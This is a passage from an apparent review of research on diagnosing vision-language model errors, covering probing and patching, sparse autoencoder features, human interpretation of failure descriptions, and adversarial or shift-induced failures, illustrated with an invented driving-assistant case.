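Only 80 of the first 500 pairs passed a manual check. In 315 of the rest, the worker was too small to identify, and in 56 another worker was still visible. Zhou repaired most of the 315 by pasting the worker back at a larger size, so the worker may look wrong beside the machine. (The counts of accepted pairs add up to 351, not 355.) When prompted directly, Qwen detected a worker in 68.7% of the near versions but only 54.6% of the far ones. Moving the worker evidently changed their visibility as well as their distance, so visibility may account for some of the 0.62.

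The larger jump, from no worker to a distant one, could also come from the pasting, since both versions contain filled-in background but only one contains a pasted figure. Pasting in a barrel of the same size instead would show how much of the jump comes from the worker and how much from the pasting.

Editing probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in unedited photographs. Qwen answered "hazard" for 62 of 70 unedited photographs in which workers kept a safe distance from an excavator. In sets of 50 photographs, it answered "hazard" for 2% with only a worker, 34% with only an excavator, 48% with the two very far apart and 98% with the two close together. Distance seems to matter more here than in the edited scenes, but these photographs show different sites, so other differences may contribute.

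Other researchers have used altered images to separate the image's effect on a VLM's answers from the effect of expectations learned from language. Zhou cites VLind-Bench, a 2025 benchmark on which almost all large VLMs relied heavily on those expectations.

### Reading information out and testing whether the model uses it

Three techniques for looking inside a model recur in this research:

- Probing trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as the presence of fog, from the model's internal activity.
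- Ablation removes or blanks out part of that activity and measures how the answer changes.
- Activation patching copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another, to see whether the answer changes.

Probing shows that information is present, whereas ablation and patching test whether the answer depends on it. To see why these can differ, imagine a driving model whose internal state has only two numbers. The first, n, is 1 if a barrier is near and 0 if it isn't. The second, b, is 1 if there is a barrier at any distance. The model makes an emergency stop whenever this score is positive:

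score = 0 × n + 2 × b − 1

A distant barrier gives n = 0 and b = 1, so the score is 1 and the car stops needlessly. A probe could read n perfectly, which would show that the model represents distance, but the last step multiplies n by zero. Patching in n = 1 from a picture of a near barrier therefore leaves the score at 1. Blanking out b lowers the score to −1, and the car no longer stops.

Zhou found something similar in the two construction models. A probe of Qwen's internal activity ranked a near version above a far one 82% of the time, compared with 68% for the score behind its answer. For InternVL, the figures were 91% and 63%. In 154 of Qwen's 263 false alarms on the edited pictures, probes correctly detected the worker, the excavator and the distance between them.

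However, the distance probe did no better than chance on the unedited photographs, at 52%. It may have learned something specific to the edited scenes, in which one upright worker moves along one strip of ground. Zhou concludes that the models encode the distance but don't use it. The evidence supports this conclusion well for the edited scenes, but on real sites the models may not encode the distance.

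A negative result from ablation is also hard to interpret. Zhou searched for individual neurons or attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) that cause the false alarms, but found none whose removal stopped the false alarms without also making the model miss real hazards. The cause may be spread over many parts, or other parts may take over when one is removed.

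### Right answers in the middle layers

Zhang's *Encoded but Disconnected* is a more general study of unused information. It covers three small VLMs and 200 wrong answers from each to POPE's yes-or-no questions. To read the middle layers, Zhang applied each model's own final output step to them, as if the later layers didn't exist, and checked which answer came first. An error counted as "encoded" if the right answer came first in at least one layer of a chosen range. Zhang then patched the activity of whole layers:

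| Model | Errors with the right answer in the middle layers | Answers corrected by layer patching |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.5% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 91.0% | 0 of 44 |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.5% | At most 1 of 50 |

Zhang concludes that the middle layers contain the right answer but that the final answer doesn't depend on it. Both claims are less certain than the table suggests.

The right answer appeared in the middle layers in 95 to 100% of the cases where the model wrongly answered "no", but in fewer than 5% of the cases where it wrongly answered "yes". A middle layer that leaned towards "yes" for every picture would produce this pattern even if it contained no information about the picture, because "yes" is the right answer whenever the object is there.

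One of Zhang's attempts to fix the errors fits this explanation. Adding the middle layer's prediction to LLaVA's final output corrected 122 of the 142 errors classed as encoded but unused, but none of the 51 errors in which the model had wrongly answered "yes". It also corrected six of the seven errors for which the middle layers had not ranked the right answer first. Pushing every answer towards "yes" would have much the same effect. Zhang reports that applying one such correction to every question doesn't raise overall accuracy.

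The patching test has a different problem. Zhang patched in activity from a picture that the model had answered correctly and whose right answer was the opposite of the original picture's, so that the patch couldn't simply carry the right answer across. But suppose the right answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" and the model answers "no". The patch then comes from a picture whose right answer is "no", so it would be unlikely to produce a "yes" whether or not the model uses its middle layers. The absence of corrections is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

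A better test would start from pictures in which the model correctly finds an object, then remove the signal for "yes" from the middle layers. If the model then answered "no", that would show the signal affects its answer. If it still answered "yes", Zhang's conclusion would be much stronger.

Patching individual attention heads produced one exception. In InternVL3, patching a single head in layer 20 corrected 13 of 50 answers in one sample and 16 of 50 in another. In the second sample, patching a neighbouring head corrected none, and random noise of the same strength corrected seven. The head's output didn't correspond to "yes" or "no", so its role is unclear. The same search found nothing in Qwen. The paper reports 12,600 runs for that search, but the dimensions it lists multiply to 100,800.

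### Failing to see, to use or to know

A model may fail because it doesn't see something, doesn't use what it has seen, or lacks a fact it needs, such as what a particular warning sign means. Sharper images might help a model that can't make out the sign, but not one that doesn't know what the sign means.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separate these three kinds of failure by asking follow-up questions. They studied four open VLMs on questions that require outside knowledge, for example where an insect in a photograph comes from. They first removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image. The procedure for the rest runs as follows:

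1. Ask whether the picture shows a pale tussock moth, then ask the same about three other insects. The model recognises the moth only if it answers "yes" and then "no" three times. A model that guessed would pass one time in 16.
2. If it passes, ask the original question: "What area is this insect native to?"
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the moth's name in the question. A right answer now means that the model had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. A wrong answer means that it probably doesn't know the fact.

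In one example, a model recognised a moth but placed it on the east coast of North America instead of in Europe and Asia. In another, it mistook the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City, and so put it in Beijing. All four models sometimes misidentified the subject and sometimes identified it but got the fact about it wrong. Probes could partly predict from the models' activity whether an answer would be right, but gave only a weak signal about whether the model lacked the fact or had failed to retrieve it.

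Vo and colleagues stress that their categories record the results of these tests and don't establish causes. The recognition test is also fairly easy, because it supplies the name and the three alternatives are random insects that may look nothing like a moth. A model that couldn't have named the moth by itself might still pass. If it then answered the third question correctly, the procedure would classify the failure as one of fact retrieval, even though the model failed because it couldn't name the moth.

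For REVELIO, Chaudhary and colleagues compared how well a VLM recognized concepts with how well it answered safety questions. Before each question, they gave the VLM pairs of true-or-false statements, one that a concept was present and the other that it was absent, and counted how often it judged them correctly. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 3 Flash with medium thinking. The failure rates are averages over the combinations that REVELIO's searches tested, so they don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary scenes.

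| Concept | Statements judged correctly | Failure rate on the safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: tipped glass | 99.8% | 27.5% |
| Kitchen: running child | 98.6% | 24.4% |
| Kitchen: covered outlet | 92.7% | 21.8% |
| Kitchen: barefoot child in no danger | 62.1% | 33.6% |
| Driving: wet road | 100% | 25.5% |
| Driving: nearby obstruction | 97.6% | 27.0% |
| Driving: distant barrier | 38.5% | 24.5% |
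| Driving: approaching an intersection | 20.9% | 27.0% |

The tipped glass is the clearest case because Gemini almost never misjudged the statements about it, so a failure to recognise the glass can explain hardly any of the wrong answers. The outlet is less clear because recognition errors could account for up to two-thirds of the failures, if each misjudged statement came from a different scene that also led to a wrong answer. Some of the remaining failures may be reasonable disagreements about whether a covered outlet is dangerous.

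The statements may also cue the model to detect things it would otherwise miss. A model that correctly labels as true a statement that there is a tipped glass may fail to detect the glass when the question is only about safety. A high rate in the first column shows that the model can recognise the concept, but not that it does so every time.

The results for distant barriers are harder to interpret. Random guessing would get 50% of the statements right, and Gemini got fewer right in one setting. Gemini in its other settings and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got between 26% and 50% right. Yet Sonnet named the barrier when it explained its needless emergency stop in fog. The statements may have tested something more specific than whether a barrier was visible, such as its distance.

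The driving company could adapt both methods. For each error involving a barrier in fog, it could ask the assistant whether there is a barrier and how far away it is. It could then describe the scene in words and ask what the car should do. If the assistant still gives the wrong answer, fog in the picture can't be the whole explanation. The assistant may be wrong about when to stop, or the company's rule may be debatable.

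### Which step of the reasoning fails

Answering a question can require several steps, and each may fail in its own way. To name the furniture to the right of a white refrigerator, a model has to find the refrigerator, check its colour, look to its right and name what is there. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such steps in Qwen2.5-VL-3B using 3,500 questions from GQA, a dataset that lists each question's steps and the positions of the relevant objects in the picture.

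They replaced the model's activity for the relevant object with the average for the whole picture, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the right answer:

drop = log P(right answer before) − log P(right answer after)

With natural logarithms, a fall in probability from 0.60 to 0.15 gives a drop of 1.39. The largest drop across the layers shows how strongly the answer depends on the object. Comparing right and wrong answers gave four patterns:

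| Step | Dependence on the object | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting an object | Stronger when the answer is right | The model fails to locate the object |
| Relating objects | Stronger when the answer is wrong | The model locates the object but misjudges the relation |
| Checking or naming a property | Strong in both cases | The model fails to turn what it has encoded into an answer |
| Filtering or choosing between options | Weak in both cases | The model relies on expectations from language |

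Another experiment blocked different routes through the network. Failures to select an object depended mainly on processing within each position, while failures on multi-step relations depended on late layers where the answer draws directly on the object. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the pattern for properties recurred most clearly, and the patterns for selecting and relating objects varied more with the vision encoder.

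These diagnoses describe the average for each kind of step, so they can't identify the cause of any single error. The questions the model got wrong may also differ from the others in ways that affect the drop, for example by involving smaller objects. The invented driving case could fit the second row, since the assistant might locate the barrier but misjudge its distance. To find out, the company would have to run the same test on its own model and images.

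### Turning internal activity into named features

Probing can find only properties that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest others. It is a small network that rewrites the target model's activity as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. In its simplest form, training reduces

loss = |z − ẑ|² + λ × Σ|h|

where z is the original activity, h is the list of features and ẑ is the activity rebuilt from that list. The first term keeps the features accurate and the second keeps most of them at zero. To name a feature, people or a language model look at the images that activate it most. If these all show fog, the feature gets the label "fog".

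*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for examining a VLM's mistakes in this way. Its SAE turns each list of 1,024 numbers from a CLIP vision encoder into 32,768 features. To find the features that matter for an answer, the tool multiplies each feature's strength in each part of the picture by the attention from the answer to that part. A feature with a strength of 5 in an area with 60% of the attention contributes 3, while a feature with a strength of 8 in an area with 10% contributes 0.8. Users can then switch features off and see whether the answer changes. They often have to switch off a whole group, because otherwise the same concept returns through a related feature.

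Three examples with LLaVA-Next-8B show what the tool can do:

- The model answered that a cup was on a surface when a gloved hand was holding it. Features for gloves were active. When the researchers asked instead whether the cup was on a surface or "on a hand with a mitten", the model answered correctly.
- The model answered that an elderly person with a walking frame was sitting. Features for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and switching them off changed the answer to "standing".
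- The model described a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit as a duck. Switching off the duck features and strengthening the rabbit ones changed the description to a rabbit.

The second example is the best evidence of a cause, because the researchers changed only the suspected features. The first is weaker, since the new question nearly gives away the answer. Asking the same question about a cup that really was on a table would show whether the model was using the picture. The examples also can't show how common each kind of failure is, because there is only one picture of each.

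*FailSAE*, by Ma and colleagues, uses a larger number of features to predict errors. It studies CLIP and SigLIP models that classify images, using an SAE with 49,152 features. A second network takes the 300 most active features for an image and predicts whether the classification is right and, if not, whether the image is ordinary, corrupted or altered by an attacker. For one CLIP model, the second network chose correctly among these four options for 88.0%, 76.3% and 73.0% of the images in three standard datasets, more often than the methods it was compared with.

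When the classifier failed, features specific to one class became weaker, and ambiguous or stylistic ones became stronger. This describes how failures differ from successes, but a feature can predict an error without causing it. The training set contains many images that the researchers had blurred or covered in noise, so a feature that responds to noise would predict errors well even if the noise caused them through other parts of the model. The last stage of training also adjusts the SAE to predict errors better. Although 300 features predict the errors as well as the full set, a person would struggle to read that many as an explanation.

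Some causes may have no feature of their own, so someone who relied on named features could miss them. Zhou trained SAEs on Qwen's activity and looked for single features that could tell the edited construction scenes apart. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best feature for the presence of a worker scored 0.86, and the best for an excavator scored 0.83. The best feature for whether the two were close together scored only 0.55, although a probe that combined all the activity in the same layer reached 0.82.

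### Whether the features deserve their labels

A label based on the images that most strongly activate a feature can be wrong in the same way as the name of a cluster. For example, a feature labelled "fog" may respond to anything grey and blurred. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tests such labels by using them to make predictions. A VLM captions each square of a 16-square grid laid over each image. A language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's strength in each square, and proposes a label. It then reads the captions for ten other images and uses the label to predict the feature's strength in each square.

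The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. If the actual strengths in four squares are 0, 2, 8 and 10 and the predictions are 0, 4, 6 and 10, the correlation is 0.94. If the label didn't help, the correlation would be near zero.

Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision encoder and dataset, the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Average scores for the simple type of SAE that Lim and colleagues used were between 0.15 and 0.35. These labels therefore contain some information, but on average they predict the features poorly. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, as expected.

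Low scores don't necessarily mean that the features are meaningless. The captions may leave out what a feature responds to, and many of the proposed labels were generic. Chiaburu and colleagues also had 16 people do the task for only two features, using pictures instead of captions. For the feature that the language model had labelled "branches", people scored 0.51 on average and the language model scored 0.66. For "water", people scored 0.63 and the language model scored 0.88. The correlation between people's scores and the language model's was 0.62 across 14 pictures, but with so few pictures, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

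Measures that take less effort can't replace such a test. All 27 combinations rebuilt the original activity accurately, including those with the worst labels. Among the 21 possible pairs of seven SAE quality measures, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and two of those three correlations were in the opposite direction to what SAE theory predicts.

If the driving company found an SAE feature labelled "fog", it could test the label on the 50 pairs of simulated scenes. The feature should become stronger when the company adds fog, and stay about the same when it only lowers the contrast or paints the buildings grey. If the feature passes, the company could switch it off on images of barriers in fog to see whether the assistant's errors depend on it. The company should also switch off a few other features of similar strength, to check whether any disturbance of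 that size changes the answers.

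## Whether people draw the right conclusion from what they are shown

Many tools that group errors leave the description to an engineer, who looks at a page of failures and writes down what they have in common. When a program writes the description, a driver or developer still has to decide which situations it covers. Either reader can end up with a false belief about the model, even if the earlier steps were done carefully. Most studies of how people interpret this evidence concern image classifiers and object detectors, and the most thorough of them dates from 2023.

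### A test of 180 descriptions

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe the failures of a small image model that reports which objects appear in everyday photographs. The researchers chose five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and counted an error whenever the model missed one in a photograph.

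They grouped the photographs of each object in three ways. Domino uses CLIP embeddings, and PlaneSpot uses the target model's internal activity and its confidence. The third method, a control, grouped errors picked at random. They took four groups per object from each method, 60 in total, and three students described each one.

A student saw 20 photographs from a group, with red borders around the failures, along with the model's average accuracy for that object. The student then wrote one description and marked the photographs that fitted it, without knowing which method had produced the group.

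To check a description, the researchers ranked the photographs by CLIP similarity to it, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the object. They excluded 44 descriptions that had fewer than 15 matches, which left 136 to check.

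| Source of the groups | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 | Correct: main check | Correct: compared with all photographs of the object | Correct: the same, with a different search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 11.5 | 51% | 37% | 68% |

In the main check, about half the descriptions were correct. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Students who saw random errors wrote a correct description 35% of the time. Everyone who wrote descriptions had seen some errors, so it is unclear how much of that 35% came from general knowledge of what is hard to see in a photograph.

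The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers searched for matching photographs. The last two columns use the same comparison, but the final column's search favours photographs that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone. That change raised the share of correct descriptions from 37% to 68%. The three methods ranked in the same order with both searches, so the ranking is a firmer result than any single percentage. The matching photographs came from the same collection as the groups, so they may have included some that the students had already seen.

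### Why a coherent group can mislead

Among the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that a description was more likely to be correct if it fitted nearly every picture in a group. The rank correlation between the number of photographs that fitted a description and the size of the model's drop in accuracy was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall.

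They suspect the cause is that these tools look for groups with many errors, and so may pick an unrepresentative sample of a larger group. The invented driving test shows how this can happen. It includes 150 images of open roads in fog, on which the assistant does no worse than its average. A tool that favours errors could show all 12 failures along with eight similar successes:

| | "Barrier in fog" | "Open road in fog" |
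|---|---|---|
| Images shown | 20 | 20 |
| Shown images that fit the words | 20 | 20 |
| Failures among the images shown | 12 | 12 |
| Failures among all matching images | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 150 (8%) |

An engineer who sees only the two pages has no way to tell which description is true.

The instructions may have made the problem worse. Students had to describe as many of the 20 photographs as possible, rather than say what set the failures apart from the successes. If they had been asked for the difference, they might have noticed that the successes looked the same as the failures.

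Newer methods still rely on coherence. For example, Konforti and colleagues rank groups by a score that rewards coherence, even though the groups contain only errors and so can't show a failure rate.

### Readers who disagree

All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, including one where they all wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For another 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. The test for equivalence was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. At least one annotator matched 48 pairs, and the two disagreed on 22 of them.

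Some of the disagreement probably comes from the rule that each student could name only one concept. In a pilot study without that rule, people often combined two, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes beside a striped animal. If a group contains two kinds of failure, students who can name only one may give different answers without being wrong.

People who agree on the wording of a description can also disagree about which images fit it. To check for "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues had to decide whether a person standing near the giraffe was enough. They required food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They also note that "far away from the camera" does not specify a distance.

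Such choices can greatly change a failure rate. Suppose three engineers sort the 150 images of barriers by whether they show a "barrier in fog". The first counts only thick fog and picks 30 images, of which the assistant got 24 wrong, a failure rate of 80%. The second picks the 50 images the company had in mind, with 30 errors (60%). The third includes light mist and picks 80 images, with 32 errors (40%). Adding a limit, such as "fog that hides anything more than 50 metres away", would make the engineers' selections more alike.

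The study had only 15 participants, all students, and used a small model far simpler than a current VLM. A radiologist looking at X-rays might spot the shared feature more reliably than a student looking at skis, or might bring stronger assumptions. Because the students wrote the descriptions themselves, the study didn't test how well people understand ready-made ones.

### Ready-made descriptions

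In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared ready-made descriptions with ones that people had refined. A user of their tool, AdaVision, types a description such as "stop sign", and the tool finds matching pictures among five billion web images. The user marks some of the target model's answers as right or wrong. AdaVision then looks for more pictures like the failures, and the user can reword the description in response.

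For six kinds of object, the researchers took five descriptions per object from AdaVision and five from each of two versions of Domino that write their own captions. They then tested image classifiers on 50 new pictures for each description:

| Pictures | Failure rate: ViT-H/14 (strong) | Failure rate: ResNet-50 (weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain photographs of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Standard test set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
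| Domino, captions from a language model | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The figures for Domino leave out captions that were nonsensical or didn't mention the object. These made up 61.6% of the language model's captions and 33.3% of the captioning model's. One was "a photo of setup by banana". A coherent caption could also be wrong about the failure. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" described a group of errors well, but the stronger classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched the caption.

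Domino's descriptions contained some information about the stronger model's failures, though much less than the refined descriptions. The model failed on 1.3% of plain photographs from the same web collection, and Domino's usable captions raised that rate to between 7% and 9%. Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's descriptions do little better than the baselines. That is true compared with the standard test set, but that set's definition of failure counts more answers as wrong, so the plain photographs are a fairer comparison.

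Domino's good result with the students is compatible with the poor captions, because the students saw its groups of pictures without its captions. The two studies used different models and different definitions of success, but together they suggest that a person looking at a useful group may describe it better than these early captioning programs did.

Newer language models write much more fluently, which can make their mistakes harder to notice. In *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the VLM LLaVA answered questions about each of an object detector's errors, and GPT-3.5 summarised the answers for each group of errors. Six driver-assistance experts rated whether each summary was correct for its group. They agreed with 65% of the summaries, disagreed with 14% and were neutral about the rest.

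The 65% can't be compared directly with the students' 51%, because nobody tested the summaries on new images. The experts saw only examples of the detector's errors, so they could judge whether a summary fitted those images but not how often the detector failed on similar ones.

They also had no way to confirm the causes. According to one summary, a dog detector made errors because it mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think the towels and pillows were more likely hiding part of the dog. Two experts found the summaries superficial, but looking at the pictures helped them find errors in the labels, including a missing label for a car that the detector had found.

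### From reading a description to using it

A reader can understand a description and still not know what to do. For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a warning on types of cases where the AI was unreliable, such as a note that it was right only 20% of the time. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be wrong on seven of the ten cases with warnings and on one of the other 20.

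On reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, people who saw both the AI's answers and the warnings did significantly better than people working alone. On each of the three tasks, they did not do significantly better overall than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings.

With one pair of woodpeckers, the warnings clearly helped people correct more of the AI's mistakes, which people who saw only its answers often accepted. With fake reviews, the warnings made no significant difference on the cases they covered, probably because people who knew the AI was likely to be wrong still couldn't tell whether the review was genuine. Similarly, a driver can ignore the assistant's mistake if the barrier is visible, but needs different advice, such as to slow down, if the fog hides it.

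In this experiment the warning appeared beside every case it covered, so nobody had to work out from its wording when it applied. Drivers would have to work that out themselves unless the car could detect fog and barriers reliably enough to display the warning.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, taught people the descriptions beforehand. In their earlier work, people had to work out for themselves where a simulated AI was unreliable. Only half described those cases accurately, and that half later performed better than the rest. In the new study, a language model wrote the descriptions. A program searched for counterexamples, both among the cases a description was meant to cover and among those it wasn't, and the language model used them to revise the wording.

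When people looked for traffic lights in noisy images with the AI's help, those who had first learned these descriptions were 5.2% more accurate than those who hadn't. On multiple-choice questions, the same kind of training had no effect, and showing people only recommendations about when to trust the AI made them less accurate. So even well-tested wording may help with one task and not another.

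None of these studies gave people descriptions of a current VLM's failures and checked which new images they thought each description covered. The driving company could do this cheaply by giving ten drivers the phrase "barrier in fog" and asking each to sort the same 100 street images by whether the phrase applies.

### What to put in front of a reader

The best evidence for showing counterexamples comes from a study of CLIP. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, asked 22 people with machine-learning experience to find out which pictures of people the model associates with the word "CEO". For each picture, a program compared its rank for two captions:

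change = percentile for "a photo of a CEO" − percentile for "a photo of a person"

A picture at the 75th percentile for "CEO" and the 40th for "person" would score 0.35, meaning CLIP associates it with CEOs more strongly than its resemblance to a typical picture of a person would explain.

One set of participants saw a list sorted by this score. Many of them named a group "formal wear" although it contained only men in suits. The others used VLSlice, which could also show similar-looking pictures with the opposite score. One of them began with nearly the same group, looked at the counterexamples, changed the name to "men in suits" and then searched for women's formal wear separately.

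People using VLSlice built significantly more coherent groups, but the two sets of participants reported almost equal confidence (5.7 and 5.5 out of 7). VLSlice also offered clusters, a search box and a plot, so the counterexamples may not explain the whole improvement.

Since confidence is such a poor indicator of accuracy, asking readers whether a tool helped them is a weak test. A reader who has been misled could still give the tool the top rating. *CLEAR* (2025), which describes a tool for summarising language models' errors, reports a user study of this kind, in which 12 people rated the tool's usefulness.

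For "barrier in fog", the company could give its engineers a page with the following:

- **A random sample of everything that matches.** About 12 of 20 foggy barriers should be failures. A random sample of 20 open roads in fog would include only one or two, so the misleading group in the earlier example would no longer look convincing.
- **Close counterexamples.** These would include barriers in clear weather and open roads in fog, most of which the assistant handles well, along with borderline cases such as light mist.
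- **The failure rate, the counts behind it and a comparison.** The page could set the 28 failures on 50 new foggy barriers from the invented follow-up test beside the five on 50 barriers in clear weather, with the interval for each.
- **Whether anyone has tested the description.** *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), which audits the failures of language models, presents the output of a search as candidate subgroups, not as confirmed findings. One such candidate combines three properties and has a 95% error rate, which a reader could easily mistake for an established fact.

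A driver needs much less information. Cabrera and colleagues recommend short descriptions that include what to do and cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

### Letting readers test their own wording

After seeing a group of failures, several of the students wanted to see how the model did on more pictures, and one wanted to retrieve other images to check how good a description was. AdaVision let 40 people do this, eight of whom tested a captioning model, a kind of VLM. On average, the 40 people found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a plain search that didn't learn from their markings. Twelve of them found at least two distinct kinds of failure with AdaVision, while one person did with the plain search.

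But a search that looks for failures gives too high a failure rate, because it shows pictures similar to earlier errors and puts the most likely failures first. For their comparison with Domino, Gao and colleagues avoided this by searching again with only the final wording and leaving out pictures that users had already seen.

An example from VISLIX shows how easily such a test can go wrong. One expert noticed snow in some pictures and searched for cars in snowy weather. After the expert adjusted how close a match had to be, the group contained eight missed cars and five false alarms. The tool reported that the detector had found 27% of the cars in this group, which works out at three of 11, compared with 78% across the whole test. This looks like strong evidence that the detector performs poorly in snow.

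However, the search covered only the explanations of errors. The program then added successes whose embeddings were very close to one of those errors, so it could have left out many snowy cars that the detector found. A fair test would search all the images for snow before looking at the detector's answers.

Zhang and colleagues built a tool in which users discuss possible failures with a chatbot, choose the most promising descriptions and submit them for matching and a statistical test. With a similar tool, an engineer at the driving company who tried "barrier in poor visibility" might see that the assistant handles most barriers at dusk well, and narrow the description to "barrier in fog". The final description would still need to be tested on new images.

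## Failures that no available description captures

An engineer can narrow "barrier in poor visibility" to "barrier in fog" because people can see fog and already have a word for it. But "barrier in fog" covers only 30 of the invented driving assistant's 80 errors. Some of the other 50 may be isolated mistakes. A failure can also recur reliably and still lack a good description. People may be unable to see the cause or may have no word for it. The describing model may also fail to detect the cause, or the cause may lie partly in the question rather than the picture.

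### Causes people can't see

Changing a picture in a way no person would notice can make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and many used to regard such examples as flukes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they arise because image classifiers rely on real patterns in the data that people don't perceive. They point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

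To test this, they altered training pictures imperceptibly so that a classifier mistook each one for another class, then gave each picture the label of that other class. A dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained new classifiers on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on ordinary ones:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Accuracy on part of ImageNet (photographs) |
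|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label always the same for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. In the last row, everything a person could see pointed to the wrong label, so the classifiers must have learned from patterns people couldn't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, nobody can expect an explanation that is both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

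Later work limits this argument. Li, Wang and colleagues used several methods to train networks on the invisible patterns alone in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). On one set of small photographs, ordinary training with labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy that the same method reached on unaltered pictures. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match different versions of one picture, kept only 7.4%. When trained on the visible patterns, the two methods kept 88.0% and 77.5% respectively. The invisible patterns therefore look more like shortcuts that suit one kind of training. CLIP's training is also contrastive, but it matches pictures with captions, so the result may not apply to CLIP.

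Some adversarial examples may not involve patterns in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separated pictures that exploit such patterns from pictures that fool only one trained copy of a classifier. When they applied the small rotations, crops and colour changes used in the classifier's training, ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of those specific to one copy went back to the right label. Errors specific to one copy depend on its weights, so the picture contains no pattern that a description could name.

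A VLM can have the same problem. The vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 cuts each picture into squares 14 pixels wide. *SmoothShift* (2026) shows an adversarial picture where shifting the whole image by three pixels restored the right answer, but shifting it by 14 did not. Both shifts leave the scene looking much the same, but only the 14-pixel shift keeps the same pixels together in each square. The cause is how the pixels line up with the model's grid, which a word like "fog" could not express.

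Changes that nobody designed to fool a model can also alter its answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes", then "no" after they moved the picture two pixels to the left. Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed the answer at least once for 17% of their test images with this model and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and for 19% with GPT-4o. A single shift changed the answer 6 to 8% of the time. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that several kinds of harmless alteration changed the answer of a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, at least once for more than a third of images.

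These errors are partly describable. In one benchmark that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, shifts affected 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. "Counts unreliably" is therefore a fair description, but no one can use it to predict which copy of a picture the model will get wrong.

A failure may have a cause that people can't see but can describe simply, such as the type of camera that took a photograph. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) used 730 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same thing taken with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. An encoder had to match each photograph to its partner. A model with a nearly perfect score could fall below 85% when all the wrong choices came from the same type of camera as the photograph being matched. Across 47 encoders, those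 trained on images and text together, like CLIP, were the most sensitive to traces of the camera.

"Photographs from older cameras" is an ordinary description, but a person or a captioning model is unlikely to come up with it by looking at the pictures. The driving company can look for such causes by recording the camera, compression settings and software version for every image, then searching these records along with visible features such as fog and barriers.

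### When people have no word for the cause

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so familiar words can mislead. If a researcher labels part of a network "sentiment", readers will assume it matches the human idea. A new word would remind them that it probably doesn't. They cite earlier research in which four top chess grandmasters learned unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, which shows that people can learn at least some machine concepts.

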